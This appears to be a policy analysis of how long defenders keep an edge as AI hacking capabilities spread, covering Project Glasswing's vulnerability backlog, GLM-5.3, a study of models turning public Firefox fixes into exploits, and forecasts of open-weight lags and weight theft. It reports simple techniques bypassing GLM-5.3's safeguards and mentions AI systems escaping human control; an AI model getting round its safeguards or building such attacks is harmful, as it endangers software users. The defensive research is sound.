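In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She argues against trying to keep a dangerous capability from terrorists indefinitely, because that would mean policing smaller and smaller computers. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

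Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, which Toner supports for limited periods, or by forecasting a capability earlier and starting to prepare sooner. She thinks the buffer for AI help with known biological threats had already begun when OpenAI reported that its Deep Research tool was close to giving novices meaningful help.

Toner does not promise that this will work. The buffer may be too short if several threats arrive at once or somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes released models much better at hacking, as extra post-training did for GLM-5.2. Her argument covers only misuse by people. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because nobody has experience with machines more capable than humans.

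Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe what the preparation could consist of. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability while taking as given who has it. Avoidance makes a harmful use more difficult or more costly, defense keeps it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterward. Their examples include these:

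| Type of adaptation | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Loss of control to AI decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International agreements to prosecute attackers | Limits on automating high-stakes decisions |
| Defense | AI tools that find and fix flaws | Human oversight, audits, protection for whistleblowers |
| Remedy | Backup power, plans for rapid repair | Removing harmful AI systems from their posts |

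Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls on AI models, and they expect it to fall short without deliberate effort and money. Adaptation also requires people to agree on the danger, institutions that can act on it, and often international cooperation. Societies, for example, took decades to act on the harms of smoking after those harms were widely understood.

AISI applies the idea to hacking and describes the open-weight lag as time for defenders to prepare. It means defenders who can use the most capable closed models, so a hospital or water company without access benefits much less. AISI's estimate of the lag covers only cyber capabilities.

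### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave access only to about 50 selected partners. It said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. heise online reports a debate over whether the real reason for limiting access was caution, publicity or a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations would join the project.

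By May 22, according to Anthropic, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. At Mozilla, which makes Firefox, repairs kept pace with discoveries. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with roughly 420 over the previous 14 months. Willison (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, who said defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively."

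Progress was much slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use, and which often depends on volunteer maintainers. Anthropic searched this software itself and reported flaws to the maintainers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the early counts of reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) published the later ones:

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
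|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over 164 days, the patched share of reported flaws doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog roughly tripled because Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

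That calculation probably exaggerates the danger, because some reports are wrong, duplicate others or describe flaws that hardly matter. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without that check. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as low-severity flaws, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

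VulnCheck, which sells data about security flaws, counts only 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. Neither figure includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly made to their own products.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws it credits to Anthropic, and concluded that the talk of danger was overblown. The low number could mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers or that defenders fixed them in time, so it doesn't show whether the project worked.

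In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejects the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic released too few details. If he is right, some attackers may have had comparable tools all along, and Glasswing's partners had less of a head start than they thought. However, Anthropic cites AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Those simulations test more than the ability to find flaws, so the result is only partial evidence against Schneier's view.

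Whatever lead the partners had was mostly gone about five months after the announcement. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write for Anthropic that models with similar capabilities have now arrived. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. *GLM-5.3*, a post on the hosting company Donweb's blog, reports that in one comparison GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic benefits if customers distrust a free competitor, and the security blogger jyn acknowledges that motive in *a year to fix security* but agrees with the warning.

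### When attackers see the fix first

Software makers often publish a fix before users receive it. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can see a fix while most people's browsers still have the flaw. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap.

Working for Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes for Firefox into working attacks in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack let an attacker read a file on a user's computer when the user visited a web page. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

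Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but all the Firefox research cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment. An attacker starting from nothing would therefore pay more than $1,000 for the first success. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so later attacks should be harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, though a stronger model or better instructions might have succeeded.

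Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, which may still be too slow. If a fix becomes public just after one update and reaches users in the next, an attacker who needs two days to build an attack has five days left to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then getting them to users faster. Keeping the source code secret doesn't fully solve the problem, since Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built complete attacks from 8 of 21 Windows patches without seeing the code. Ament and colleagues have not tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

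The study also affects how to interpret Glasswing's results, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, even if users have not installed it. Until they do, attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw.

### Whether institutions can act in time

Toner's strategy fails if governments and companies waste the buffer, and the open-source backlog suggests they easily could. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and that some asked the company to slow down. Volunteers also get tired. From September 17 to October 6, the group that catalogs security flaws for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paused its security work. Gascón (2026) says in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the checking and patching in that community. No emergency came during the pause, but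 it lasted almost three weeks while GLM-5.3 was already public.

Normal disclosure rules also delay publication. Researchers usually publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if the patch comes sooner. If a patch is finished just before the 90-day limit, the details could stay private for about 135 days, most of the five months that Glasswing's partners had. The delay protects users who update slowly, so abolishing it would make the patch gap worse.

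Defenders who control their own code have moved much faster. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own software without going through volunteers. Better reports also help. KIberblick, which runs a small AI-assisted search and checks every finding before reporting it, says maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. This is a small sample from an interested party, but it suggests that spending money on checking reports and paying maintainers could help defenders get more done in a preparation window. Some protections, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs, don't depend on any particular patch.

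Some threats, including biological ones, have no equivalent of a software patch. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for disease, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, though she stresses that she isn't an expert in biosecurity. These measures would make an attack harder to carry out or reduce its harm, but some could take longer to put in place than the open-weight lag, so governments would need to start work based on a forecast, before any model has the capability.

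Hedging is even harder for someone who fears autonomous AI itself. Bernardi and colleagues describe a gradual scenario in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient. Human oversight and limits on automation could help there, but they would help less against a rival's system already acting outside anyone's control. Toner doubts that adaptation will work in that case.

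Holding back may also leave a hedger with less practical knowledge of how to defend itself. Direct evidence on this is scarce, but Mozilla's experience supports the worry. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the Firefox team attributes its progress both to more capable models and to its own improved techniques for steering them and filtering out false findings. A team that had never used such models would probably have had to learn those techniques under pressure.

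Unlike Glasswing's partners, a strict hedger would have only bounded tools for searching its software, but it could study its autonomous system in a sealed test network. It would probably learn a good deal about software flaws but less about real attacks, because a test network without active defenders can't show how an autonomous attacker responds when people try to stop it. The hedger could partly correct for this by having its own security staff defend the network.

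### Whether open weights help defenders

Supporters of open-weight models object that restricted access leaves most defenders out. Even after its expansion, Project Glasswing had room for about 200 organizations. Anyone can use an open-weight model, and AISI lists advantages that matter for security work: users can keep sensitive data on their own computers and adapt the model to their needs, and no provider can change or withdraw it. Mythos 5 customers, who had no such guarantee, temporarily lost access.

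According to Donweb, Lambert noted on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. The Firefox study shows that the capability exists but doesn't measure how often criminals use it. Ament and colleagues take no position on whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

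Both sides may be right about different defenders. A small company that could never have joined Glasswing gains a useful tool from GLM-5.3, as Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge. But attackers get the model on the same day, and they need only one unpatched flaw. Defenders who already had access to a stronger closed model gain less from the release and lose their advantage over attackers.

A staged release offers a compromise. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work. Z.ai plans a two-week delay, about as long as maintainers take on average to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so users would have almost no time to install the patch. A longer delay would help more defenders, unless another developer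 published a similar model in the meantime.

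## Estimating how long a head start lasts

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long a hedger's head start lasts, but the evidence on lags, training costs and repairs allows a rough calculation. It combines separate sources, and several of its inputs are assumptions.

A rival can get a model of a given strength by training one, waiting for somebody to publish one, or stealing one. It then has to turn the model into a working autonomous system, which takes some conversion time:

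rival's latency = shortest of (training, release, theft) + conversion time

head start = rival's latency − hedger's activation time

The activation time is how long the hedger needs to switch on its own finished system, including testing and approval. The advantage ends once the head start is shorter than the time needed for defense, even if the hedger is still ahead.

The table applies this to a capability that the hedger's stored system has and a closed model has just reached. All figures are in months, and the defensive task takes six months.

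| Case | Release lag | Conversion | Activation | Head start | After a six-month defensive task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 months too short |
| Middle | 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 month too short |
| Long | 10 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 5 months to spare |

The lags come from the comparisons of open-weight and closed models. Four months is Epoch AI's average for early 2026, six is the middle of the range for autonomous work, and ten is the upper end on private benchmarks. The other inputs are guesses. The conversion time could be zero because a rival can build and test its scaffolding on an older model while it waits for a newer one.

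These cases assume that the defensive task needs the hedger's autonomous system. If bounded tools can do the task, work can start at once and activation time doesn't matter. The hedger then has 4, 7 or 12 months, and the 7 months in the middle case are enough. If the hedger's system matches the laboratories' private models, a delay before release like the 114 days in the Mythos example would add almost four months to every case.

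### Why waiting usually beats training

If training costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year, the access-time formula implies that a rival with $10 million would wait about 19 months before it could afford to repeat a $100 million run. That is more than three times the middle lag of six months. For training to be as quick as waiting out a six-month lag, the rival would need about $49 million, because costs roughly halve in that time. It would need $62 million for a four-month lag and $30 million for a ten-month one. These budgets are too low, because they leave out failed experiments, the time the run takes and any methods the rival still has to discover.

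A rival can also take a published model and train it further. Z.ai made GLM-5.2 much better at building attacks in about two months of further training. A rival that did the same with an older release might reach the capability before anyone published a model that had it.

Stealing a model's weights is the quickest way to catch up, when it works. RAND, an American research organization, points out that an attacker with the weights can use the model without repeating the investment in data, methods and computing that produced it.

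### If releases stop

If nobody publishes a match, the head start lasts longer. In the earlier example, the rival with $10 million had a latency of 25 months, including six months of work once it could afford the run. Subtracting the middle case's activation time of two months gives a head start of 23 months, up from 5. A rival with $50 million could afford the run in about six months, so its latency would be about 12 months and the head start about 10.

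Open-weight releases seem unlikely to stop completely. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that bans on open models are impossible to implement in practice. Training a model close to the frontier costs little compared with deploying it widely, so if the United States banned such models, another country would eventually train and release them. Developers also have commercial reasons to publish. The industry publication State of AI notes that closed weights may protect a capability lead but let foreign models win over developers. It cites Reflection AI, which raised $2 billion as an American open-weight laboratory.

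A partial stop, in which only Chinese developers quit publishing, is easier to imagine. According to Raschka, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If American developers stayed that far behind the frontier, the lag would eventually settle at around six months instead of three, so most of the 23-month head start would never appear.

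### Using a range of lags

An average lag can make a plan look safer than it is. Raschka gives release-day lags of 64, 71, 95, 130 and 175 days for five prominent open-weight models. A defender who needs 100 days would have had too little time in three of those five cases, even though the average lag is 107 days.

Five models are a very small sample, and Ergo was not the best open-weight model when it came out. The choice of test adds uncertainty. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind, while Cloutier and colleagues say the same model finally closed the gap to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was more than a year old by then.

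Averages of completed lags also leave out gaps that nobody has closed. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) found that, after 11 months, open models still hadn't matched OpenAI's o1 on *WeirdML*, a test built from unusual machine-learning problems. An estimate should count this as a lag of at least 11 months. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can include such cases.

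### Release and theft as monthly risks

Survival analysis works with hazards. A hazard is the chance that something happens this month, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the monthly chance of theft is *h*, the chance of at least one theft in *t* months is

1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>

With a 5% monthly chance, the result over a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or about 46%.

The 5% is illustrative, but a few sources indicate the rough scale. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, defines security levels by whether a developer has a 95% chance of stopping a given class of attacker from stealing its weights in under two months. If a developer only just met this standard and faced such attackers all year, its weights would have about a 26% chance of being stolen. Dean expected China to steal the leading American model in early 2027, and thought a developer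 would need about 12 months to go from resisting criminal gangs to resisting the most capable states.

Dean also considers the theft of methods, which are harder to protect because the most valuable insights might fit in a kilobyte of text and employees can remember them. Stealing them would help a rival train its own model sooner, but wouldn't give it the finished model.

Traders on a small play-money market, Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models…*, put the chance of such an announcement before 2027 at 41% in May 2026. That is about 7% a month over the remaining seven months for four companies combined. One automated trader thought 18% was more reasonable, or about 3% a month. Another pointed out that there had been no documented theft from a major laboratory in the market's two and a half years. That record is limited evidence of a low risk, because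 a 5% monthly risk would produce 30 months without a theft about one time in five, and companies may fail to notice a theft or choose not to announce it.

The chance of a release is low in the first two months, judging by Raschka's shortest lag of 64 days, and then rises. A lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late releases, can represent this. Suppose the median is 6 months, with an 80% chance that the release comes between 3 and 12 months.

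In the middle case, the hedger needs two months for activation and six for defense, while the rival needs one month for conversion. The hedger therefore finishes in time only if the rival gets no model for seven months.

| What the estimate includes | Chance that defense finishes in time |
|---|---|
| A lag of exactly six months | 0% |
| An uncertain lag with a median of six months | 39% |
| The same, plus a 5% monthly chance of theft | 27% |
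| The same, plus a 20% chance that nobody publishes a match | 36% |

The average lag in this distribution is 6.9 months, which gives an average head start of 5.9 months. Even without theft, the hedger fails at a six-month task about three times in five, although the average head start is almost as long as the task.

### Inputs that move together

The table treats theft and release as unrelated for convenience, but they are probably related. Rapid AI progress could shorten the release lag, make conversion easier and give thieves better hacking tools, all at the same time.

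Suppose the lag is equally likely to be 3 or 9 months, and conversion is equally likely to take 0 or 2 months. If the two are independent, the rival's latency is 3, 5, 9 or 11 months, each with a 25% chance. If both depend on the pace of progress, so that they are short together or long together, the latency is either 3 or 11 months, each with a 50% chance. The average is 7 months in both cases, but the chance of the worst outcome doubles.

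A simulation can handle such links without a simple formula. In each run, the program picks a pace of progress at random, then picks a lag, a conversion time and a theft risk consistent with that pace. It finds the rival's quickest route, subtracts the activation time and checks whether defense finished first. The estimate is the share of runs, out of perhaps 10,000, in which it did. Surveys could supply some of the inputs. For example, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts and experienced forecasters when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.

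Changing one input at a time to see which ones alter the answer is more useful than adding runs, which doesn't improve the assumptions. In the middle case, cutting activation from two months to one raises the chance of success from 39% to 50%, before accounting for theft. Unlike the release lag, activation time is under the hedger's control.

### A reserve that moves with the frontier

So far the calculation concerns one capability, whose head start shrinks by a month every month. A hedger that keeps replacing its stored system can stay ahead for longer. Suppose the rival advances at the same speed as the frontier, and the hedger advances at a fraction *r* of that speed. If the head start is *H* months at the outset, then after *t* months it is roughly

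*H* − (1 − *r*)*t*

The table starts from the long case's 11 months.

| Hedger's speed compared with the frontier | Months until the head start falls to 6 | Months until it reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Never | Never |
| 90% | 50 | 110 |
| 75% | 20 | 44 |
| 63% | 14 | 30 |
| 50% | 10 | 22 |

METR's tentative estimates imply that Anthropic reached 1.9 times its old pace with AI doing research, and would have reached about 1.2 times without it, or 63% of the faster pace. A hedger that kept autonomous agents out of its laboratory while its rivals used them might therefore progress at roughly 63% of their pace. The estimate is very uncertain, and Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration from AI in its own work.

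The straight-line formula is probably too pessimistic over long periods, because a slower hedger can also learn from published research and download the same weights as its rival. If the rival relies on open-weight models, the head start would stop shrinking once the hedger built on those models too. The remaining head start would depend on which of them could turn a model into a working system sooner.

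Renewal doesn't remove the risk of theft, because there is always a current system to steal. If the chance of theft is 5% a month, the chance of at least one theft in three years is 84%. The hedger could regain its lead with the next generation, but the rival would keep what it had stolen.

### How published forecasts have done

Forecasters have made several dated predictions about open-weight models, and some are now old enough to check.

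Dborin (2026) made the boldest forecast. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* fitted a straight line to open models' lag on Artificial Analysis' main index and extended it until the lag reached zero, about six months later. Dborin didn't take this forecast very seriously. When Dborin repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag on coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other benchmarks had grown moderately.

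The trend line was off from Raschka's 93-day lag on December 3 by about three months, and the flat average was off by a little less than two months. Raschka used a different index from the same firm, so this comparison is only a rough test.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that found a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and expected it to shrink rapidly. Epoch AI's later averages were three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. Much of the apparent fall since the 2024 report must come from a change of method, because the three-month average also covers 2023 and 2024. Someone who predicted in October 2025 that the average would stay the same would have been wrong by only one month.

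Forecasts about Claude Mythos Preview came closer to the hedger's question because they concerned a capability that its developer was holding back. Sempere (2026) reported in April that forecasters at Sentinel, which monitors global risks, gave a central estimate of December 15, 2026 for an open model with Mythos-level capabilities, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. GLM-5.3 brought similar hacking ability about five months after the Mythos announcement. If hacking ability is the measure, the central estimate was more than three months too late, but the actual date was well within the range.

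In a later forecast, Sentinel gave a 73% chance, with a range of 65% to 80%, that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch AI's index by March 2027. The 73% is the geometric mean of its forecasters' estimates, and the range runs from the lowest estimate to the highest. A narrow range therefore shows that the forecasters agreed, but not that each of them was confident. The question also counts closed Chinese models, so it could resolve "yes" even if no model that people can download had reached 160.

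An anonymous project, *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* (2026), gave an 85% chance that open-weight models would match Mythos Preview in reasoning, software engineering and cybersecurity by the end of 2026. For each skill, it fitted a growth curve to the best scores so far, then refitted the curve to 1,000 random resamples of the data and counted how many of the refitted curves reached the target in time. According to *The Metric*, the project's methods page, the main curves rest on only five or six models. Resampling so few points can't show whether the curve is the wrong shape.

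The project then multiplied the three probabilities as though the skills were independent. A model that improves in one usually improves in the others, so this biases the combined probability downward. Another problem biases it upward. The project estimated that open-weight models were 6.1 points behind in reasoning and gaining about 2 points a quarter. At that pace, they would close the gap in January 2027, just after the deadline. GLM-5.3 did pass the cybersecurity target, Mythos Preview's 83.1% on CyberGym, in August.

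FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, estimated a 13% chance that an open-weight model would lead a major leaderboard for at least a quarter of 2027, and broke the question into steps that readers can check. It gave a 35% to 45% chance of any open-weight model taking first place, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance of then holding it for 91 days in total. Holding it that long looks hard because the median leader keeps first place for about seven weeks.

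### Keeping score and revising

Vague forecasting questions are hard to score. On the forecasting site Metaculus, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked whether an open-source model would be at the frontier at the start of each year. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and the site annulled the question for 2026. A planner should therefore specify in advance which test to use, what score counts as a match and whether the weights must be public.

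A common measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 85% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 0.72 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Ranges can be tested by how often they contain the true value, which for 80% ranges should be about eight times in ten. The CIA's 1948 estimate would have counted as a miss, since the Soviet bomb came before the earliest date the CIA considered possible.

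Planners can also test a method on the past by picking an old date, making an estimate using only what people knew then, and comparing it with what happened. The comparison should include the predictions of no change, because a complicated method that can't beat them isn't very useful.

Some events should change the estimate before the next scheduled review:

| Observation | Input to revise | Effect on the hedger |
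|---|---|---|
| A leading open-weight developer keeps its best model closed | Release lag | More time, except against that developer |
| An open-weight model catches up on private tests of long tasks | Release lag | Less time |
| Somebody quickly trains old weights into a much stronger agent | Release lag and conversion | Less time |
| A rival obtains many more chips | Training and conversion | Less time |
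| A laboratory confirms a theft of weights or methods | Theft risk | Less time |
| Unpatched flaws accumulate | Time defense needs | The same head start runs out sooner |

Chip supply may matter most for forecasts that extend a trend. Sempere, discussing Sentinel's forecasts, said that Chinese models would reach the predicted level if current trends continued, but that a chip shortage could stop them.

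Time that passes without a matching release also changes the estimate of how much of the head start remains. If six months pass without one, the lognormal distribution above gives a 78% chance that a seventh will too. Simply subtracting those six months from a six-month lag would leave no time at all.

The hedger can measure its activation time directly by rehearsing the whole process, including the approvals, in a sealed facility. If the plan allows two months and the rehearsal takes four, the head start in the middle case falls from five months to three, regardless of what the rival has done.
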